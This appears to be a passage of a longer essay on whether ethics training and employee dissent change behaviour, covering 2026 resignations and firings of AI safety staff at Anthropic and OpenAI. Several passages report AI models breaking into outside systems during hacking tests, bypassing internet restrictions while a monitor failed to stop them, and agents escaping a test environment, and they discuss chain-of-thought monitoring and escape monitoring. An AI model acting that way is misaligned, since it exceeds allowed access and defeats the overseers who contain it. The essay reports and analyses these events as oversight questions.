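In a draft review, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel found only four usable data sets, two on honesty in laboratories and two on students' donations to charity. Together they suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect on behaviour, though he thought the evidence too limited for a firm conclusion.

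Schwitzgebel then ran a better test with Cokelet and Singer. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they divided 1,332 students from four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group studied the ethics of eating meat, and the control group studied the ethics of giving to charity. Both groups read an article, could watch a related video, and then met a teaching assistant for a 50-minute discussion.

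The researchers used records of campus purchases rather than asking students what they ate. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, which reported the results as the team presented them in 2019, meat fell from 52 to 45 percent of meal-plan spending in the group that had discussed it. The share showed no sign of returning to its old level in the two months for which the team had data.

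A fall of 7 percentage points is large for one reading and one discussion, and its size made the psychologist Strohminger suspicious. She told Scientific American that she wanted the effect to be real but could not rule out some other difference between the groups, and that another nudge might undo it just as easily. A second study makes a fluke less likely. For *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the same team had 730 students in three other classes read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism, and showed half of them a video with footage of factory farms. Students again bought less meat. Jalil and colleagues had also found a similar effect in a separate 2020 study.

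Whether arguments persuaded the students is less clear. Schwitzgebel suspects that the discussion mattered most, because some teaching assistants and classmates may have mentioned that they were vegetarians, making vegetarianism seem more normal. He thinks the video came next and the reasoning last, though Cokelet and Singer give reasoning more credit. Schwitzgebel's explanation would be more useful to anyone who wants to change behaviour in a company, since a lab can more easily arrange for respected colleagues to say what they do than produce a decisive argument.

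These studies show that teaching can change conduct, but not that it usually does. They also concern choices that one person can make alone. A student who decides against a hamburger can buy something else without anyone's approval.

### Choosing an employer

Ethical concerns are harder to act on when choosing a first job, because doing so may mean giving up pay. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from universities that required some ethics teaching. The respondents ranked six considerations in their job search. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01.

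The survey also compared each person's concerns with the companies to which they had applied. For instance, a respondent who objected to military uses of her work might have applied to Amazon or Alphabet (Google's parent company), both of which have military contracts. When respondents were shown such conflicts, 55 percent of those affected said they were less likely to apply. Others cited the job market or the value of a famous name on a résumé, or said that the company would just hire somebody else.

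Abdalla and colleagues stress how little weight the respondents gave to ethics, and the average ranks support this. The 55 percent figure allows a more hopeful reading, because many of these people reconsidered as soon as they saw specific facts about a specific company. But they gave up nothing by saying so in a survey, and the sample was a small group of volunteers.

The survey also does not show that ethics courses failed. Almost all respondents had received some ethics teaching, so there is no comparison group without it. Without the teaching, respondents might have ranked ethics just as low, or they might have had fewer ethical concerns to override. Someone who ranks ethics low may also still have firm limits. For example, a person can care most about pay and still refuse to work on weapons.

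### What practitioners can do about their concerns

In a 2023 study, David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their concerns and what they had done about them. They found that even fairly senior engineers often could not resolve their concerns, and that insecure jobs and company incentives held them back. According to Abdalla and colleagues, the engineers typically worried about how others would use a technology, over which they had limited influence, rather than about its design.

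Abdalla and colleagues also describe research by Widder and Dawn Nafus on how AI work is divided into stages, with one team building on what another has made. Engineers tended to see the ethical consequences as belonging to some later stage. A course could teach engineers to think about later stages, but other people would still handle them.

Some companies employ specialists to raise ethical questions. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed such workers for a 2023 study and found that they struggled in organisations built around product launches. The results of their work were hard to express in the numbers companies used to measure success, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising an issue therefore became a personal risk, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds.

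*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) found that 14 of 22 software practitioners whose priority was meeting release deadlines said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of 25 whose priority was satisfying investors. People who put quality first reported significantly less interference. The groups are small, and people who feel strongly about ethics may notice more conflicts, but the pattern agrees with the interviews.

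The interviews help explain why trained and willing people fail, but none of this research can measure how often objections succeed. Interviewers hear mostly from people who remember a conflict, and employees may not think to mention a concern that a manager fixed quickly. Employees also may not know what happened to their objections after a decision moved to a higher level.

### Ethics inside the approval process

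An organisation can also build ethics into its approval process. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required researchers to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harm to society. The following year the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, where one of many questions was whether the paper discussed negative effects.

Either version may lead researchers to think briefly about misuse, and perhaps to do so earlier in their next project. But they write the statement after the experiments are over, when they are eager to publish. The uses of a general method are also hard to foresee, so a vague statement may still be sincere. The requirement applied only to publication, so a company could fully comply and still release any product.

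Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots had allowed them to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document containing the rules was genuine, called the passages an error and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

An ethicist should have found this rule very easy to reject, and it is not clear from the published facts why it was approved. The ethicist may have approved a document of more than 200 pages without studying every example, objected and been overruled, or accepted reasoning that looked sensible inside the company. In any of these cases, approval by someone with training and an ethics title did not prevent a rule that Meta could not defend in public. One failure doesn't prove that such a post is useless, since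 nobody outside Meta knows which other rules the ethicist had stopped.

None of the trials and surveys of codes and courses followed trained people into a frontier lab and measured whether the lab then released a different model or delayed one. A lab could run something close to such a trial by training a random selection of its reviewers, giving every review team the same file on an invented model with a serious fault, and counting how many teams recommended release. This would test the reviewers' advice, not the lab's final decision, but it would be much closer to a real release decision than a questionnaire for undergraduates.

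### Training everyone at once

The best case for training is that it may change what a whole group regards as normal, and that a small change in each member can add up to a large change in what the group does.

Suppose five reviewers vote on a model with a serious fault, and three objections are enough to hold it back. Each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of wrongly approving it, independently of the others. The panel will stop the release about 6 percent of the time. Now suppose that training cuts a reviewer's chance of wrongly approving the model by one-fourth, the size of the effect that Kowaleski and colleagues found for misconduct. That chance falls to 60 percent. If one reviewer takes the training, the panel stops the release about 9 percent of the time. If all five take it, the panel stops the release about 32 percent of the time.

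A trial that trained one person per panel would find almost no effect, even though training everyone could be well worth the money. The example makes two assumptions that favor training. It treats reviewers as independent, but real reviewers read the same reports. It also treats the panel's objections as binding. If the panel only advises, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does, an executive who overrules half of its objections will halve its effect.

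A shared code may also help people who already have doubts to express them. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) quotes the philosopher Michael Davis's 1998 argument that a professional code is central to advising engineers and judging their conduct. McNamara and colleagues tested only whether reading a code changed a private answer. Even if it doesn't, a code could still be useful in a meeting, where an engineer can say that a plan breaks one of her profession's rules, not just that she dislikes it.

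OpenAI had a written standard against sycophancy, but the standard had not led to a release test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. A shared vocabulary therefore has limited effect, and it helps most when someone has the job of using it.

Ethics training might also work through hiring. Abdalla and colleagues cite interviews at the University of Colorado, which found that students were hard to interest in ethics partly because they thought employers did not value it. A frontier lab could change that belief with fairly little effort by asking applicants how they would handle a disagreement over a release and considering the answer in its hiring decisions. If lab staff behave like Kowaleski's advisers, those with more ethics training would also be quicker to leave a lab that behaved badly, which gives the lab some reason to behave well if skilled staff are hard to replace.

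The most interesting evidence for an effect on norms comes from questions in the *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* survey that had little to do with teaching. Abdalla and colleagues asked respondents for their own views and what they thought others in their field believed. About 22 percent were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but they guessed that only 1 percent of the field felt that way. For companies that harm people's mental health, the figures were 23 percent and 6 percent. People who volunteer for such a survey may care more than average, so some of the gap could be real. But if much of it is a mistake, many engineers are keeping quiet because they wrongly believe they are alone. Hearing one another's answers in a discussion class could correct that belief, even if the class taught them no ethics.

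## Two resignations in 2026: what one employee's departure can change

Within a month of each other in 2026, two people publicly explained why they had left AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, blamed the race between companies. David Robinson, whose essay about leaving OpenAI appeared on 3 October, blamed his company's culture.

### Coxon's departure from Anthropic

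Coxon, a 27-year-old who had studied mathematics, worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He started at OpenAI and spent the last four months at Anthropic. In his resignation posts, which Mathrubhumi reproduces, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. In his account, people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build superintelligence first.

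He was milder about Anthropic in interviews. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) quotes him telling WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of his two employers. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on his Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. He left because he had come to think no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together.

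Calling a company irresponsible is consistent with saying that it isn't cutting corners if Coxon thinks it is irresponsible to compete at all, however carefully a company does it.

Anthropic told WIRED that it had always acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI. It also said that developers would benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate, which is close to what Coxon wanted. Two of its senior researchers went further. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, stressing that he was not speaking for the company, wrote that employees worried more the more senior they were. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that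 AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That survey set no deadline, so the comparison understates Hubinger's pessimism.

Hubinger and Marks endorsed only part of what Coxon had said. They confirmed that people at Anthropic feared a catastrophe and did not know how to rule it out, but Hubinger wrote that he believed the company was trying its best.

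Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes critics of such warnings, who say the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. That is hard to believe of Coxon, who left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, when the company was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he had criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic. Giving up his Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about the future.

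### Robinson's departure from OpenAI

Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and, according to The Indian Express, oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models. He was therefore criticising a process he had helped design and explain to the public.

Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes his description of a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". Robinson thought this made periodic failures inevitable, and that they would get worse as the models became more capable. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and the model that bypassed internet restrictions during training in September. Infobae's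 *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports that in the second case the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it should have.

Robinson called for AI companies to protect against disaster with several independent layers of safeguards, as fields such as nuclear power and aviation do. Robinson also said that before anyone builds much more capable systems, researchers need a science that can establish whether a model will behave safely when nobody is watching.

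OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It also said it was improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. The reply is accurate, since the company had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and had paused training more than once. But it does not address Robinson's complaint that OpenAI reacts to problems after they appear, because a pause that follows an incident is such a reaction.

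Coxon's and Robinson's diagnoses have different implications for what a company could do alone. If the trouble is culture, as Robinson thought, OpenAI could hire engineers from the nuclear industry. If Coxon is right that it is the race, a company that slows down by itself may fall behind. Anthropic's accidents fit Robinson's account surprisingly well. In four incidents, its models broke into outside systems during hacking tests that the company had mistakenly connected to the open internet. That looks more like carelessness than a risk someone knowingly accepted to beat a rival, and it happened at the company whose staff, according to Coxon, understood the stakes. But hurry can cause carelessness, and Robinson complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next". According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he also thought that stronger incentives for safety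 would have to come from outside the companies, so he and Coxon disagreed less than the headlines suggested.

### "If I leave, someone else will do it"

Coxon ended his posts by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Philosophers have discussed that excuse at least since 1973, when Bernard Williams published a famous example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*.

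George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would take longer to develop.

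Williams thought something had gone wrong if the answer was that obvious. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, as opposed to what others do because we refused. Asking George to drop his deepest commitments whenever doing so would do more good treats him as a channel for good and bad results, and Williams called this an attack on his integrity. One can object that it is self-indulgent for George to keep his own hands clean while a zealot builds the weapons. But Williams has at least shown that "someone else will do it" doesn't settle the matter.

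An example from the chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) counts in the older chemist's favour. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Parfit points out that 110 people will live if you go elsewhere, instead of 100. He argues that you should be guided by the difference you make, and joining the four makes no difference to the miners because they will be saved either way. The mistake is to claim a quarter of the miners as your share and conclude that joining the four saves 25 lives, which is more than ten.

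This supports the idea that replaceability matters, but it is not a reason to stay in a job. If a pretraining researcher is easy to replace, neither leaving nor staying makes much difference to the lab's progress. He ought to work where he would be hard to replace, which for someone with Coxon's knowledge might be at a regulator, at an outside evaluator or on the lab's own safety team.

Parfit also thought it was a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman makes a difference to whether he dies. Both have still acted wrongly, because together they killed him. Similarly, a researcher who helps with a reckless project cannot excuse himself by saying that others would take his job. This explains how he can be to blame, but not what he would achieve by leaving while everyone else carries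 on.

Real replacements are also less perfect than the ones in these examples. A lab needs time to find a replacement, and may have to take that person away from other useful work. And if the people who worry most are the ones who leave, the lab will gradually fill with people who worry less. The older chemist's remark about zeal therefore applies most strongly to the employees who are most tempted to leave.

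Companies use the older chemist's argument too. Coxon and Marks both say that labs keep building partly because they fear that less responsible competitors would otherwise develop the technology first. George knew who the other candidate was, but a lab is guessing about its rivals, and it has a financial interest in guessing that they are worse.

### Small chances and slack

Shelly Kagan offered a different answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). His example is a shop that orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time it has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises, but one in 25 triggers a new order, and no customer knows whether she is the one. Each purchase therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise 25 more chickens, so its expected effect is one more chicken.

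The same arithmetic applies to a resignation. If one departure has a 1 in 100 chance of tipping an outcome 100 times as large as one person's ordinary contribution, its expected effect is equal to that contribution made with certainty. Even tiny chances matter a lot when human survival is at stake. With a world population of around eight billion, an act that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average.

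The same reasoning can also support staying, because a safety researcher who stays may have a small chance of noticing a disastrous fault. She has to compare two small chances with very little evidence about either.

Mark Budolfson raised a more damaging objection in 2019. Supply chains have slack, so a shop throws away some stock and does not pass every lost sale back to the farm. One customer may therefore be far less likely to make a difference than Kagan supposed. Organisations also have slack, because they employ more people than they need on any given day.

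Suppose one member of a 40-person pretraining team is thinking of leaving, and each of the other 39 independently has a 5 percent chance of leaving this year. The team can lose four people without a delay, but a fifth departure delays the next model by five weeks. Her leaving causes that delay only if exactly four others leave. The chance of that is about 8.5 percent, so her expected effect is a delay of about three days. If the team could instead lose nine people, and a tenth departure delayed the model by ten weeks, her leaving would matter only if exactly nine others left. The chance of that is about 1 in 11,000, so her expected effect would be a delay of about nine minutes.

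The effect of her leaving therefore depends on the slack, which employees can rarely measure. If she thinks both versions equally likely, the expected delay is still about a day and a half, nearly all of it from the first version. Kagan is right that probably having no effect is different from certainly having none, but Budolfson is right that she can't assume her effect equals an average share of the team's output.

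The calculation leaves out two effects that could matter more than the lost work. One resignation may encourage others. A public resignation can also influence people outside the company, and the team can't offset that by having spare staff take over the work. Coxon's posts probably affected Anthropic much more than the loss of a researcher who had been there for four months.

### Complicity without making a difference

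According to Reporter.gr, Coxon said he was leaving because he did not want to take part in the industry's rush. That reason holds even if his departure does not slow the rush. Christopher Kutz defended reasons of this kind in *Complicity* (2000), a book about responsibility for wrongs that many people commit together.

Kutz uses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 as an example. Thousands of airmen took part, and many bombed a city that was already burning. Almost any one crew could have stayed home without changing how many people died. Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the destruction, because each intended to do his part in it. He argues that people who knowingly join a group's project are accountable for what the group does, whatever difference they make individually.

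Kutz's account implies that a person who writes the safety report for a reckless launch is partly answerable for it, even if her report was honest and a colleague would have written a worse one. She may want the launch to go well or privately hope that the company calls it off, but either way she intends to do her part in a process that ends with a release. Robinson did this job 12 times. Kutz would allow that the report writer's part differs from that of the executive who gives the order, and that people can reasonably respond to the two of them differently.

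The account gives no grounds for condemning anyone until someone has shown that the shared project is wrong. Hubinger might say that his project is making AI safe, and that Anthropic is only where he does it. That answer is stronger for research that anyone could use than for work required before a particular release.

Other philosophers think Kutz sets causation aside too quickly. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), hold that complicity requires an act that at least might have contributed to the wrong. They also argue that a complicit act can be the right one overall. They discuss the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994, where perpetrators of the genocide controlled much of the food and medicine. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left the camps because its aid was strengthening the killers. Other sections stayed longer because the patients still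 needed doctors. There were serious moral objections to both choices, but it is hard to say that either group of doctors behaved badly.

Lepora and Goodin's view applies better to AI labs than the idea that complicity always requires people to leave. Under their view, a safety employee deciding whether to leave would weigh how bad the project is, how much her work advances it, and how much good she does there that nobody else would do.

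### The case for staying

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave one of the clearest arguments for staying in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a rushed lab whose leaders care little about catastrophic risk, but where about ten employees take it seriously. Even with little computing power and less authority, they could add safeguards that need few resources, such as basic monitoring for AI agents that try to escape. These might prevent some disasters, and nobody outside the company could install them. The attack on Hugging Face gives the argument some support, because OpenAI already had suitable monitoring software but was not using it on those tests.

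Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson said he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but that the speed of work there made this next to impossible. His experience suggests a limit to Shlegeris's argument. Ten people can add a monitoring tool, but they would find it much harder to persuade the company to work more slowly.

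A more awkward reply is that good people lend credibility to a company that may not deserve it. A customer or senator who sees respected researchers at a lab, and a long safety report with every launch, may reasonably infer that someone careful is in control. James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in the Johnson administration, described a related problem in a 1968 article about Vietnam. Officials who doubted the war fell into what he called the effectiveness trap, keeping quiet to preserve their influence for some later, more important argument. Those who did speak up became official doubters, whose colleagues listened politely, felt better for having heard the other side, and continued as before.

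Cal Newport, a computer scientist, is harsher about people who stay. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he attacks Hubinger and Marks for announcing that their work might kill everyone and then continuing with it. He doesn't believe current methods will produce superintelligence. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, AI agents that run for days with hacking tools and little supervision, and that the labs could stop developing them and lose almost no revenue. Newport unfairly says the two researchers declared no interest in stopping, which neither of them wrote. But if he is right about the revenue, the race is a much weaker excuse for staying than Marks makes it sound.

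Robinson's essay made news because he had spent years writing the reports he now thought inadequate, and Hubinger's warning did because he still worked at Anthropic. An employee who stays, speaks plainly in public and is willing to leave may have more influence than one known to be loyal. This requires an employer that tolerates criticism, as Anthropic apparently did in September.

### What followed, and what the resignations caused

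Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), and Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million views two days after he posted them. Not every view means that someone read the posts, and many of those who did had probably heard the message before. Several researchers had already left labs with public warnings. Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher, resigned in February 2026 to study poetry, and Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Nolan points out that this time important people still at the company publicly agreed. The summer's break-ins had also made the warning easier to believe, so the posts may owe much of their success to events that Coxon had nothing to do with.

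Politicians responded quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Lori Trahan said it was time for Congress to act. Sanders had called for safeguards before, and Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, notes that Trahan had already introduced a bill. The resignation gave both an occasion to repeat what they wanted, and there is little sign that it changed either one's mind.

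The companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's posts, Anthropic published a longer assessment of its hacking incidents and admitted that it had made too strong a claim about what its models had believed. Despite the timing, Anthropic had almost certainly begun this work before the posts, because it had found the fourth incident in August and then searched about 481 million transcripts for others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his proposal to slow the industry down four days after the posts, and Infobae mentions the two events in that order. But Amodei and other executives had made similar appeals before Coxon left, and in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published or how strongly he wrote, but he would probably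 have said something anyway.

Even fewer changes can be attributed to Robinson's essay so far. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, and the company's reply described measures it had already announced.

The 2024 departures from OpenAI are a useful comparison because more time has passed. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned that May. They had jointly led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His complaint was more specific than Coxon's or Robinson's. OpenAI had publicly promised his team 20 percent of its computing power, and he said the team had been struggling to get what it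 needed.

The immediate result was bad for the work he cared about. According to Lawfare, OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as its leaders left. By August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including co-founder John Schulman's. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, so the field kept their skills. But such moves strengthen the labs that worried people trust and weaken the others. Investment advisers with more ethics training similarly left firms that were having scandals. Anthropic itself began in 2021 when its founders quit OpenAI. Coxon considers it the more responsible company, but its founding also added a competitor to the race he fears.

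OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee within two weeks of Leike's statement. The timing makes it plausible that the resignations hastened the decision, but nobody at OpenAI has said so. The company was also starting to train a new model, which was another reason to set up the committee.

The effect of one departure in 2024 is much easier to trace. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that April, refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although refusing put his shares at risk. He gave details to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, who reported that OpenAI had been requiring employees to sign such agreements to keep shares they had already earned. Within days Sam Altman apologised, and the company released former employees from the agreements.

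Kokotajlo had a document that OpenAI could not defend and a demand that it could meet quickly. Robinson wanted a different culture, and Coxon wanted an agreement among rivals and governments. OpenAI could not have met Coxon's demand alone, and it could have claimed to be meeting Robinson's without changing much. These differences may explain the results better than the courage or seniority of the people involved. Leike had complained about OpenAI's safety culture in May 2024, and Robinson left more than two years later with much the same complaint.

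## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers: the conditions for speaking up

OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni while they were still arguing for more caution inside the company, unlike Jacob Coxon and David Robinson, who chose when to leave. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), published on 1 October, was among the first reports of the firings.

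Wang helped lead the team that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni also took part in the investigation. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Such monitoring works only while models keep writing out their reasoning. In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see.

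### Two accounts of the dismissals

On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times, describes what followed. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear automatically. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research and was helping METR with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

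Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email.

The researchers answered these charges in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to The Information and say the article damaged their work on an agreement between companies. Korbak was talking to METR because that was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation after the investigation had begun. Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she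 opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies, and that the company had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the reply. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company adds that each researcher broke the rules more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluator.

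Both sides agree that the researchers had criticised OpenAI openly, that Korbak and Balesni used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and that Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether anyone passed on confidential information, whether the rules were clear, and whether the stated reasons for the dismissals were the real ones. The subject of the alleged leak is also uncertain. The Wall Street Journal describes it as the design of OpenAI's models, whereas *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the company's infrastructure.

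The researchers' suspicion is reasonable but unproven. OpenAI's explanation to Wang looks weak, since a spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with her access to the inbox itself. But according to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July petition to slow AI development, and there is no sign that OpenAI fired the rest of them, so being outspoken was evidently not enough to lose one's job. Both accounts could also be partly true, because a company may enforce a rule against a critic that it would not enforce against somebody else.

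OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it would not justify withholding the details from the three researchers. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI's reply does not make clear whether it ever told them what the further breach was.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three dismissed researchers had shared and with whom, and asked it to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by 13 November. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, but according to thezvi, all three researchers consider the access far short of what Sam Altman had promised in September.

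### What an employee's conscience needs

An employee who sees a danger can affect her company's decision only if she has information about the danger and a way to report it to someone with the power to act. She also needs some assurance that she won't lose her job for reporting it.

The three researchers had excellent information. Korbak, for instance, had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. They also had ways to raise concerns inside the company. Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's early version of the monitoring proposal in a discussion group that included OpenAI's chief scientist, and later discussed his own version with a board member and a senior executive.

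Staff had less assurance that they could speak to people outside the company. OpenAI says its policies are clear, but the researchers say the norms were shifting. A general rule against sharing secrets can be clear even if nobody has decided how it applies to an investigator whom the company has invited in. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

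They also reached people with power, though the results are uncertain. The letter recommended admitting outside auditors, keeping models monitorable and protecting open discussion, and a research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. As thezvi notes, OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, so its later conduct is better evidence.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage the remaining employees from speaking up if those employees believe they would be punished for it. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million in shares that she would lose if OpenAI fired her, and she thinks a frank conversation with an evaluator carries a 1 in 50 chance of dismissal. The conversation has an expected cost to her of $40,000,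 and most of its benefit goes to other people. A written rule permitting the conversation could remove most of that cost without any change in her character.

The four conditions are not sufficient for a warning to succeed. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, describes two OpenAI employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. There is no report that OpenAI punished the employees, who knew about the problem, had a way to report it and reached people who could fix it, but their warning failed because the executives had other priorities.

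If the account is accurate and two employees had warned about leaving those tests unmonitored, an executive who decided to do so also could not plead ignorance as an excuse for the attack.

### Years of warnings about security

A Reuters investigation that NDTV republished in November describes a longer series of warnings. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had complained about OpenAI's security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

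One complaint concerned OpenAI's practice of keeping most of its code in one shared repository, which let anyone with access see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Three of the sources also said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test models. OpenAI says that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories, that the shared one does not contain the numerical values that make up its models, and that it now reviews its tools regularly.

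Later events supported some of the warnings. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository. OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment the same month. In August, a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. The timing suggests that OpenAI acted more in response to the break-ins than to several years of complaints.

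This evidence is limited because the sources are anonymous and people whose complaints succeeded are less likely to talk to a reporter. Security also has drawbacks that a worried employee may underestimate, and managers cannot act on every warning. But the staff had an open channel to the company's leaders for years, which suggests that a channel is of little use if nobody has to respond to the concerns raised through it.

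### The company's need for secrets

The same investigation provides the strongest support for OpenAI's side of the dismissals. A leak inquiry is one way to tighten control of information, and the employees who complained about security had good reason to want tighter control. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing confidential AI technology to benefit China. In October, American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

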